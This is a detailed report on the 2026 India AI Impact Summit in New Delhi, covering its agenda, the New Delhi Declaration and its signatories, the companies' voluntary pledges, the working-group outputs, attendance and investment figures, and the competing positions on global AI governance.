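# The India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026

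## Where the summit came from and what India planned

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI), held at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology organised it through the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. It was the fourth in a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris, and the first in the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The organisers had planned five days but added a sixth for the exhibition that ran alongside the talks.

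The summit series began with frontier AI safety, a narrower subject than the one India chose. Frontier AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such harm includes the misuse of these models for weapons or cyberattacks and the loss of human control over them. Much of the argument before the Delhi summit was about whether the series should still focus mainly on frontier AI safety.

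### The three earlier summits

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union sent representatives to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they warned that the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build shared evidence about these risks, develop domestic policies proportionate to them, and meet again.

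South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a framework for measuring the severe risks of its models and define the thresholds at which those risks became intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due by the Paris summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a civil-society tracker that counted six firms in full compliance after the deadline, four in partial compliance and six that had fallen short.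 According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, twenty-seven nations also agreed in Seoul to work on common thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon.

The Paris summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, was much larger, with France as host and India as co-chair. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its priorities include jobs, energy use and wider access to AI. The statement no longer uses the word "catastrophic", and it deals with safety in one paragraph. There the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made at them, and promise to keep addressing the risks AI poses to the integrity of information.

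The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for reasons that pointed in nearly opposite directions. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not face the harder questions about national security, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its language about inclusivity and diversity, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, from a Washington think tank. Vice President JD Vance told delegates in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. (A year later the United States did endorse the New Delhi text, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes.)

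### India's plan

The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit and the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit, and India chose "impact" for its own. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from MP-IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, presents the sequence of summits as progress from aspirational declarations to implementation. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large technology companies, argues that host governments and industry have diluted the safety agenda over time.

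India's motive was economic, and its officials said so openly. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said in September 2025 that AI was probably the last chance for the countries of the Global South to "grow rich and prosperous before they grow old". Trisha Ray quoted the speech in an analysis for the Atlantic Council (2025), another Washington think tank.

That same month the government unveiled the summit's structure, which Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025) sets out. At the top were three guiding themes, called Sutras after the Sanskrit word for a thread or a guiding maxim. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), issued eight days before the opening, gives the fullest official account of them. "People" stood for AI that protects rights, improves access to services and spreads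 its benefits fairly. "Planet" covered energy-efficient systems and uses of AI that help with climate change. "Progress" meant economic growth through innovation and training, and IndiaAI's background note adds the aim of sharing out the datasets, computing power and advanced models that only some countries have.

Under the Sutras came seven working groups, or Chakras.

| Chakra | What the group was to work on |
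|---|---|
| Human Capital | Training, and help for workers whose jobs AI changes |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI that serves and represents diverse communities |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
| Science | AI in research, and scientific collaboration across borders |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI that uses fewer resources and supports climate resilience |
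| Democratizing AI Resources | Fair access to the basic resources for building AI |
| AI for Economic Development & Social Good | Productivity and inclusive growth |

Six of the seven groups are about using AI or getting access to it. India chaired every group alongside foreign co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*, and the bureau counted more than 100 countries that took part in some way.

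Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the safety group, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs, according to his interview with the Carnegie Endowment. The group held a closed-door meeting in Chennai on 11 December 2025, which the Press Information Bureau announced in *Chennai to Host Key Pre-Summit Event on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The group planned to produce the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems and reducing bias in them, and a "global governance framework for AI". A week before the summit, the AI policy publication Transformer could find few details about the framework for its article *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026).

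These documents make it fairly clear that India meant something quite different by safety than the Bletchley summit did. The Press Information Bureau's document describes the safety Chakra in terms of reliability, transparency and public confidence. It lists 13 Indian projects on topics such as bias mitigation, and a national AI safety institute that was still being set up. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

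Abhishek Singh, the chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission and one of the summit's lead organisers, gave Transformer a shorter version of the plan, with three aims. Countries would discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation. India would present itself as "the service provider for AI for the whole world". The summit would also widen access to compute (the processing power that AI models need), datasets and algorithms, particularly for the Global South.

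The official papers confirm the second aim. In a January note, the Press Information Bureau gives the summit a role in making India a global hub for AI innovation and deployment, and much of the bureau's February document reads like a pitch to investors. It reports planned investments of 1.5 trillion rupees by Microsoft, 2.9 trillion by Amazon and 1.25 trillion by Google, and projects that India's data-centre capacity will grow from about 960 megawatts to 9.2 gigawatts by 2030.

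India already had a working example of the third aim. The same document describes a government portal that offers researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, for under 100 rupees an hour. The usual world price is more than twice that, according to the document. It does not explain how other countries would get anything similar.

### The dispute over breadth

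The case for India's agenda starts with the gap between countries that make AI and those that only use it. According to Transformer, only the United States and China could develop frontier models, and most other countries had to take what American and Chinese decision-makers offered. A government in that position has good reason to care more about access, price and local languages than about safety tests on a model it will never build. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, has similarly warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

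A second argument is that the earlier safety talks left developing countries out. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that the safety field had not done a good job of including the Global South, and called this a flaw. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, made much the same criticism about the Global South's expertise and realities.

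The record supports a weaker version of this claim than the usual one. The governments of Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all attended the Bletchley summit, and the UK government's text of the declaration includes a passage welcoming policies to help developing countries build up their AI capacity. The gap is clearer among the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments, none of which came from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. No developing country had yet hosted a summit alone and set its agenda.

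It is also unclear whether India could speak for such a varied group. Deshmukh and colleagues doubt that "the Global South" is a single political subject. They point out that Rwanda and Nigeria compete with India for AI investment, and that India already sells software platforms and services to other developing countries. These sales make Singh's second and third aims harder to reconcile than they look. A country that hopes to be the world's AI service provider may want its neighbours to have more access to AI, but has less reason to want them to be able to do without one.

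The main objection before the event was that the agenda covered too much. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which organises international discussions of AI governance, told Transformer that the broader agenda could dilute what Bletchley had started. Miailhe said a good consultant, faced with seven Chakras, would advise the organisers to "push one thing, maybe two". Deshmukh and colleagues, who have little sympathy for the Bletchley agenda, also thought that the themes "can appear unfocused". Singh told Transformer, "I don't know why people would say that," and described the agenda as "quite wide and comprehensive", which restates its breadth without defending it. Singh added that the safety of frontier models was still part of the agenda.

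Ray, writing for the Atlantic Council, had a different complaint. Ray accepted the development agenda but objected to making safety a separate theme, since the other six themes depend on it. Ray's example is an AI system that advises small farmers on pests and crops. A system trained to be accurate on average will do worst in unusual seasons, and a wrong forecast can ruin a farmer if the system doesn't show how uncertain it is. On this view, a summit about farming and health is a good place to discuss safety, provided that every working group does so.

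A year earlier, before the Paris summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had issued a memo with a more detailed answer to the breadth problem. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance and safety of advanced AI. Its members would be countries that met criteria such as strong AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers or a concentration of experts. Leading companies would join as members or observers. Track 2 would cover AI in the public interest, with a wider set of countries and an agenda that the host would choose. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues reasoned that no other forum is dedicated to the most capable systems, while many others discuss AI and development. Lucia Velasco, the lead author, told Transformer more bluntly that an AI superpower has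 no incentive to discuss national security with countries at the other end of AI development.

The proposal's supporters tend to say little about the countries it would exclude. Under the memo's terms, only Track 1 members could bid to host the summits, and they would also choose the winning bids. India might well qualify on talent, but most of the countries it said it spoke for would not, and they would have no vote on how to handle risks that could reach them as easily as anyone else. Miailhe is one of the memo's 30 authors, so the two critics of breadth whom Transformer quoted by name were not independent.

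Bletchley and Seoul produced the firmest safety commitments of the series, which is the best evidence for the memo's view that a narrow forum gets more done. But fewer than half of the companies that made commitments in Seoul had fully met them by the deadline. The agenda also widened in Paris just as American policy changed, three weeks after the Trump administration took office. It is hard to tell which change did more to push safety aside, and a smaller meeting in February 2025 might have fared no better with Vance attending. After Delhi, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) renewed their case for two tracks in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update from July 2026.

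India's papers are good evidence of what the organisers wanted, but not of what anyone else agreed to. The Press Information Bureau promised "measurable outcomes" and a move from dialogue to delivery. Yet its document sets no target or deadline for any of the seven groups, and its figures mostly describe Indian programmes and investments already under way. The most specific outcome Singh hoped for was a pledge by frontier AI companies to share data with governments on how people use their models, so that governments could plan retraining for workers. A week before the opening, Singh told Transformer that this was still a "work in progress".

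## What governments and companies signed

A week before the summit opened, the companies' pledge was still unfinished, but the governments' statement was nearly complete. This non-binding statement, known as the New Delhi Declaration, is officially called the AI Impact Summit Declaration. On 10 February 2026 the secretariat of the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the EU's member countries meet, sent national delegates a "revised" draft. That draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). Between the two versions, the drafters corrected a misspelt word and a grammatical error, removed a blank for the number of countries, and replaced the placeholders "A", "B" and "C" with country names.

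The speeches and debates in New Delhi therefore had almost no effect on the declaration's wording. Any hard bargaining took place before 10 February, and after that only signatures remained to be collected. An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today said India had been expected to release the declaration on Friday 20 February but held it back for a day to gain more signatories.

### What the declaration asks of governments

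After a preamble about sharing the benefits of AI with all of humanity, the declaration goes through the seven Chakras. Governments agree that AI depends on good internet connections and that more countries should be able to afford it. They see promise in open-source applications and in copying uses of AI that have worked elsewhere. They call security and voluntary measures by industry important. They want more countries to have the infrastructure for AI research, and people in all parts of society to have access to AI services. They support training for workers and public officials, and stress energy-efficient systems because AI's demand for power is growing.

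Under these themes, the signers refer to ten initiatives that the working groups had prepared. They "take note of" seven and "recognize" the other three. In diplomatic usage, taking note of something means neither approving nor disapproving of it. Eight of the ten are labeled "voluntary", and some of those are also labeled "non-binding". The other two are playbooks, which are not binding either.

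The statements closest to promises are at the beginning and end of the New Delhi text, where governments say they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity and "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". No government promises money, a law, a report or a date. The text also lists no meetings for following up on commitments, though the Paris text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, listed several.

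Some press accounts made the declaration sound stronger than it is. Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, counts "ethical safeguards and transparency" among the declaration's ambitions, but the text mentions neither ethics nor transparency. Nolan is more accurate in noting that the signers call for wider access to AI without mentioning that a handful of countries and companies control the computing power and expertise.

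### Why the United States could sign

The US government had reportedly disliked the Paris statement's multilateralism and its language on inclusivity. The New Delhi signers still call for international cooperation, but "while respecting national sovereignty", and they back "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies "that enable innovation". The United States could endorse all of this without changing its policy.

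The declaration also renamed two of the Chakras. "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment", and "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI". The words "inclusive" and "sustainable", both in the title of the Paris statement, do not appear in the declaration, and neither does "climate". These choices closely match American preferences. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Carnegie India, recounts how the United States took "safety" out of the name of its AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The new wording was already in the 10 February draft of the declaration, but the draft does not show who asked for it.

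In the same collection, Tejas Bharadwaj treats the American and British signatures as a sign that India succeeded in balancing different approaches to AI. In the AFP report, Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, instead took the American signature as evidence that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The text fits both readings, because India balanced the approaches by leaving out anything that would have required a concession from a major power. A separate declaration that the United States signed with India on 20 February is probably a better guide to what Washington wanted. In it, the two countries promised an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

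Britain's signature is harder to explain. It had rejected the Paris statement partly for being unclear on global governance, and the New Delhi Declaration is no clearer. Britain's other complaint in Paris was about national security, on which the New Delhi signers say little more than that understanding the "potential security aspects remains important".

### Who endorsed it

The published totals differ mainly because the list kept growing. India's public broadcaster reported 88 endorsers on 21 February in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026). Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and IT, broke this down into 86 countries and two international organisations, according to *India AI Impact Summit* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, bringing the total to 91. The foreign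 ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN fund that works on rural poverty. A table in the Carnegie India collection gives 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

The list of signatories is by far the longest of the summit series. It includes Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba. Getting them all to sign was a diplomatic achievement for India, though it also suggests that the text required little of them.

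The list is less impressive as a show of support from the Global South. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries signed, compared with all 27 EU members. Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina, Malaysia, Pakistan, Thailand and Vietnam are not on the list. The missing governments did not necessarily object, since some may not have got round to signing, but India had the summit week and several months afterwards to ask them.

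### The companies' two pledges

Vaishnaw announced the Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the opening ceremony on 19 February, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). They are two voluntary pledges, and the first has a deadline, unlike the governments' declaration. Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’* gives the fullest account of the terms.

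Under the first pledge, companies will study how people use AI for economic purposes. By the next AI summit, they will publish "statistical insights" from usage data that has been anonymised, aggregated and sorted into categories. They can publish these figures themselves or contribute them to an international project, and they must keep their privacy promises to users.

This is weaker than the data-sharing with governments that Abhishek Singh had hoped for, because the companies decide which statistics to publish. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the safety working group, defended the pledge in the podcast interview *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). He argued that understanding how jobs in a country will change requires knowing how people there use AI, and that adoption differs by country and sector. That is a good argument for figures broken down by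 country and sector, which the pledge, as Millennium Post describes it, does not require. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published studies of how people use their chatbots in 2025, so the pledge may add little to what those two companies already do.

The second pledge is about testing AI systems in more languages and cultural settings. The companies will evaluate their systems in "a subset of languages and cultural contexts", and they can choose the tools, the benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and the systems they test. A company could keep this part of the pledge by testing one older model in Hindi and Spanish on benchmarks it wrote itself. The companies will also work with local organisations on tests for underrepresented languages.

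*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the pledge a "massive step forward" but explains why it could still turn into box-ticking. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, and translating English tests does not solve the problem. A health test written for a Western country may barely mention tuberculosis, which is common in India, so a Hindi translation would miss questions that Indian users are likely to ask. Bhatia and colleagues recommend bringing in local experts, as Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project did when they worked with Indian community health workers on a set of tests called Samiksha. They also want companies to publish their results and let independent researchers run their own tests. In the terms that Millennium Post reports, the pledge requires neither.

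Neither pledge limits what a company may build or release, as the Seoul commitments did.

India's IT ministry counted 13 signers of the commitments, according to Asianet Newsable. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, names 11 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. None of the 11 is Chinese. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, on the official summit website, includes the commitments among the outcome documents.

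Two other companies declined to sign, according to Ravindran, who said their refusal had "unfortunately sidetracked" the process. Ravindran did not name them or give their reasons, and no second source confirms the claim. As a working-group chair, Ravindran was well placed to know, but companies had no seats in that group. The interview transcript is also machine-generated and carries a warning about errors. The claim is plausible, but gaps in the list of signers are not a sound basis for guessing the companies' names.

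### What the working groups produced

The working groups' products are more specific than the declaration, and far fewer governments backed them.

| Product | What it is | Backers | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | A framework for wider access to the basic resources for AI | 22 at the summit, 25 by April 2026 | Published |
| Global AI Impact Commons | An online collection of AI projects that have worked | Entries from more than 30 countries | Online, with over 80 entries at launch |
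| Trusted AI Commons | A shared collection of tools and benchmarks for testing AI | 22 countries and UNICEF | Not yet launched in June 2026 |
| Guidance Note on AI Governance | A list of issues for national AI policies to cover | 22 countries | Published |
| Network of AI for Science Institutions | A link between research institutions | 19 countries | Set up at the summit |
| Guiding principles on reskilling | Advice on training workers | 23 or 24 countries, depending on the source | Published |
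| Guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI | Advice on saving energy and other resources | More than 20 countries | Published |
| Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI | A partnership on access for underserved groups | 20 countries and UNICEF | Announced |

Most of these products have about a quarter as many backers as the declaration. The United States signed the declaration, and so "recognized" the Trusted AI Commons, but did not endorse the Commons itself, according to *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Centre for Public Policy Research in Kochi. Nigeria endorsed the Commons but is not on the declaration's list.

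The Trusted AI Commons is the main product of the safety group. According to CPPR, its founding document provides for a small secretariat in India, an informal steering group that meets twice a year, and volunteers who contribute material. The material would include benchmarks, auditing tools, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Each government would take what it needed and adapt it to its own laws. CPPR gives the example of Nigeria or Tanzania checking whether a system it wants to buy treats people fairly, which it might not be able to do without shared tests.

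Four months after the summit, Ravindran said the Commons had not received enough funding to do development work, so for now it would only collect and publicise tools that others had built. The organisers had started gathering material and expected to announce the collection "soon". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had agreed to direct its users to the material.

Nidhi Singh, the interviewer, asked whether companies would really share safety research that could reveal weaknesses in their products. Ravindran pointed to MLCommons, which leading AI companies fund to maintain common benchmarks and which is now working on tests for underrepresented languages. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had all supported the idea of the Trusted AI Commons, Ravindran said, but that support had evidently not yet brought in enough money.

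The Global AI Impact Commons is further along. Each entry follows a standard format that covers a project's results, its partners, and the money and staff it needed. Singh and colleagues cite Adalat AI, a system for Indian courts now being tested in Africa. According to its entry, the system succeeded because of modest costs and a common-law legal tradition, which some African countries share. That could be useful to a justice ministry, but the collection consists of success stories, and a ministry deciding what to buy also needs to know what failed elsewhere and why. Singh and colleagues suggest adding failures, and warn that without permanent staff and stable funding the collection could become an unreliable archive.

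The science network is still mostly a list of partners. Ravindran called it a great initiative but added that "we will have to see" how it and the other projects developed. Ravindran also helped to start a separate network for research on trustworthy AI. Fifteen institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched it at the summit without formal government backing.

### Would firmer texts have found any signers?

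The safety group had planned a global framework but instead delivered the guidance note, which Ravindran says is "not a framework". The note identifies issues that a national AI policy should address, including regulation, computing power and training for officials, and leaves each country to decide how to handle them. Ravindran said almost none of the note's 22 backers would have supported a prescriptive one. Ravindran also does not think one set of rules can suit every country.

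Kak criticized the declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was a little less critical. He told AFP that the most important thing was "that there are any commitments at all", and wanted governments to turn them into binding law.

Ravindran has a stake in the result, and the prediction is hard to test, but some evidence supports it. The organisers deliberately kept the companies' pledges "lightweight", in Ravindran's word, and two companies apparently still refused them. The United States also rejected the Paris text, which was not binding either.

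But the argument explains only why 22 countries would not accept a common AI policy, not why they put so little money into the Trusted AI Commons, which leaves every country free to write its own policy. A budget, a launch date or a duty to report back would not have forced a policy on anyone. Ravindran and the critics disagree less than it seems on this point, because Ravindran also wants the next summit to bring more actionable outcomes and a broader commitment of resources.

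### The road to Geneva

Switzerland will host that summit in Geneva in 2027, and the companies' usage statistics are due by then. It is too early to tell whether the companies will keep the first pledge. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, a voluntary format in which organisations describe how they govern AI and manage its risks. That seems an odd place to report statistics about who uses AI and for what. The OECD was revising the framework in March 2026.

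In an early sign of work on the second pledge at the summit, Anthropic announced locally relevant evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, three organisations working in India.

The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, visited New Delhi in October 2026 and promised "continuity between the two summits and beyond", according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). He said Switzerland would build on India's work for underrepresented regions, partly through the International Computation and AI Network, which promotes shared AI research and a fairer spread of its benefits. Bharadwaj would like Switzerland to go further by exploring an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that could independently audit AI models for countries without the means to do so. The Swiss government was still refining the next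 summit's themes that October.

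## Who came, what they said about governing AI, and how the event ran

Almost all the attendance figures come from the Indian government, and its ministries sometimes gave different ones. This makes them harder to check than the number of names on the New Delhi Declaration, which anyone can count.

### Counting the people

The foreign ministry's spokesman, Randhir Jaiswal, told a press conference on 20 February that 100 countries had sent representatives, with 20 world leaders and 45 delegations at ministerial level, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). Open's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Highlights Multilingual AI and Data Centre Push at Impact Summit* (2026), which covers the IT minister's speech on 19 February, gives the number of countries as 118. Jaiswal may have been rounding. Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an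 analysis from a Singapore research institute, gives "over 80", which is close to the number of countries that had signed the declaration by then.

Business India's *Modi with big tech players* counts 59 ministerial-level representatives and more than 100 company chiefs and other AI leaders. The first figure fits Jaiswal's count of 45 delegations if some countries sent more than one representative at that level. The best-known AI leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

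Attendance estimates range from 200,000 to 600,000. Vaishnaw said on 20 February that more than 500,000 people had visited the exhibition. The ministry's final count was about 600,000 in person, plus more than 900,000 online views, according to ANI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026). The extra day could explain the increase. Rai and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) both give 300,000. Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, which led a group of companies to New Delhi, wrote of "nearly 200,000 delegates".

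These sources may be counting different things. Some may count only registered delegates, while others include members of the public who visited the exhibition, and a person who came on three days may be counted three times. Comparisons with earlier summits are of limited use for the same reason. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) compares New Delhi's attendance with about 1,000 participants in Paris and 100 at Bletchley, but those summits were by invitation, and New Delhi had a trade fair attached.

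Most of the increase in exhibitor numbers was between forecasts made before the exhibition opened. In January, PIB's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gave the government's tentative figure of over 300 exhibitors. A later official forecast, carried by LexisNexis before the event, was over 840, and the final count was over 850. Vaishnaw also cited a Guinness World Record for involving 250,000 students. ANI gives the record's title as the most pledges to an AI responsibility campaign in 24 hours, so it does not measure attendance.

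### Counting the money

The government's investment figure also kept changing. *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (Roy, 2026) reported that on 17 February Vaishnaw hoped for as much as $200 billion for data centres over the next few years. Three days later he told reporters that infrastructure pledges had passed $250 billion, with about $20 billion more from venture capital for "deep tech", meaning start-ups built on new science or engineering. He said the number was "growing each day", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By 2 March the ministry was citing "over" $200 billion.

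Some of this money was not new.

| Investor | Amount | Period | First announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries and Jio | $110 billion | Seven years | At the summit |
| Adani Group | $100 billion | By 2035 | At the summit |
| Amazon | $35 billion | By 2030 | Before the summit |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | Four years | December 2025 |
| Google | $15 billion | Five years | October 2025 |

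According to Roy, the three American commitments, worth $67.5 billion together, were part of the $200 billion Vaishnaw hoped for. It is less clear how many of them are in the $250 billion. Rediff's *AI Summit* (2026) puts the pledges at $240 billion, and the amounts ANI lists from the ministry also total $240 billion: pledges from the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani, $15 billion from Google, and $15 billion from the venture capital firms Lightspeed and General Catalyst. If the total was reached this way, it includes at least one investment from the previous year, and Reliance and Adani account for seven-eighths of it.

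The timing matters more than the double counting. Nolan reports that Vaishnaw expects over $200 billion within two years. If Reliance and Adani spend evenly over the periods they gave, they will have spent a little over $50 billion by then. A second figure of $250 billion, in a Reuters list of deals on WDEZ's website, is Adani's own projection, which adds to its $100 billion another $150 billion that it expects its spending to trigger in related industries.

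### Who should govern AI

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, led the American delegation. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to the White House text of his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that rules must be local because needs are local, and that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He named the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, as one of the bodies that keep up "a general atmosphere of fear".

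Kratsios did support some regulation within the United States. He wanted a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property, with separate rules for each industry. Based on his speech and the American signature on the declaration, Brookings suggests that the United States may accept voluntary cooperation while refusing binding rules or new institutions.

American domestic policy has since moved further towards safety. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments reflect much more attention to risk than Kratsios showed in New Delhi, but they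 do not contradict what he said about global governance, because they are an arrangement between one government and companies.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the opening ceremony that the future of AI could not be decided by a few countries or "left to the whims of a few billionaires". In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he announced that the UN had appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is meant to give governments a shared body of evidence. The Global Dialogue would then discuss common safety measures in Geneva in July. He also asked for a $3 billion fund, a little over 1 percent of the infrastructure money Vaishnaw announced the next day, to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power.

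The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July and received the panel's first annual report. On 23 November Guterres went further and called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). It is hard to see how such a framework could bind the companies that matter most while the American position stands. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point in TIME, arguing that other governments have few means of forcing a global conversation because frontier development is so concentrated in two countries (Perrigo, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, 2026).

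China also says it wants international governance, but it had only a small presence in New Delhi. Its delegation was smaller than the one it sent to Paris, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Perrigo called China "all but absent". The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, which at least partly explains the low attendance. Vice Minister Chen Jiachang spoke at the plenary on 19 February, promoting President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative and support for AI in the Global South.

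China contributed more to the summit's documents than its small delegation suggests. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University was China's expert in the working group on resilience and efficiency and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final texts, according to his institute, I-AIIG (2026). By August, China was focusing on its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Xi has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026).

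India's position lies somewhere between these. In his speech, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for global standards, including watermarks and labels that show whether AI made a picture or a text. The next day Kratsios promised an approach that did not impose global standards. In Geneva in July, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, called the UN the appropriate platform for reaching consensus on AI governance, according to ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026). The United States had criticised that forum at the summit. Singh added that developing countries could not take part properly until they had closed "glaring capacity gaps".

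### Three meanings of sovereignty

AI sovereignty is a country's control over the AI it depends on. Everyone at the summit seemed to favour it, but Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), a participant's account, reports that attendees could not agree on what the term meant.

Modi summarized his principles for AI in the acronym MANAV, which is also a word for "human". The letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate systems. PMIndia's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes national sovereignty as "Data belongs to those who generate it", but does not specify who counts as generating it. When a hospital scans a patient, for example, the patient, the hospital and the state could each claim to have generated the data.

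In the same speech, Modi asked for computer code to be open and for AI to be a "Global Common Good". Sharing code while keeping control of data is coherent and suits a country with plenty of data and no frontier model of its own. India's approach also includes building AI at home. Vaishnaw spoke of a "sovereign bouquet" of 12 Indian models, up from the two the national programme had originally aimed for. The government planned to add 20,000 graphics processors to the 38,000 it already offered.

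For France, sovereignty meant not depending on a dominant power. President Emmanuel Macron said that India had chosen small models that run on a phone, while Europe had invested in large ones, such as those of France's Mistral. "But both chose independence, and both were right," he said, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). He did not rule out American models, as long as the cooperation respected each side's independence. He also defended European regulation and said France would keep shaping "the rules of the game" with allies such as India, as B360's *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to 'shape rules' with allies* (2026) reported. He has since warned, in The Tribune's *Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI* (2026), of a growing temptation to close AI models and use them as a "power tool".

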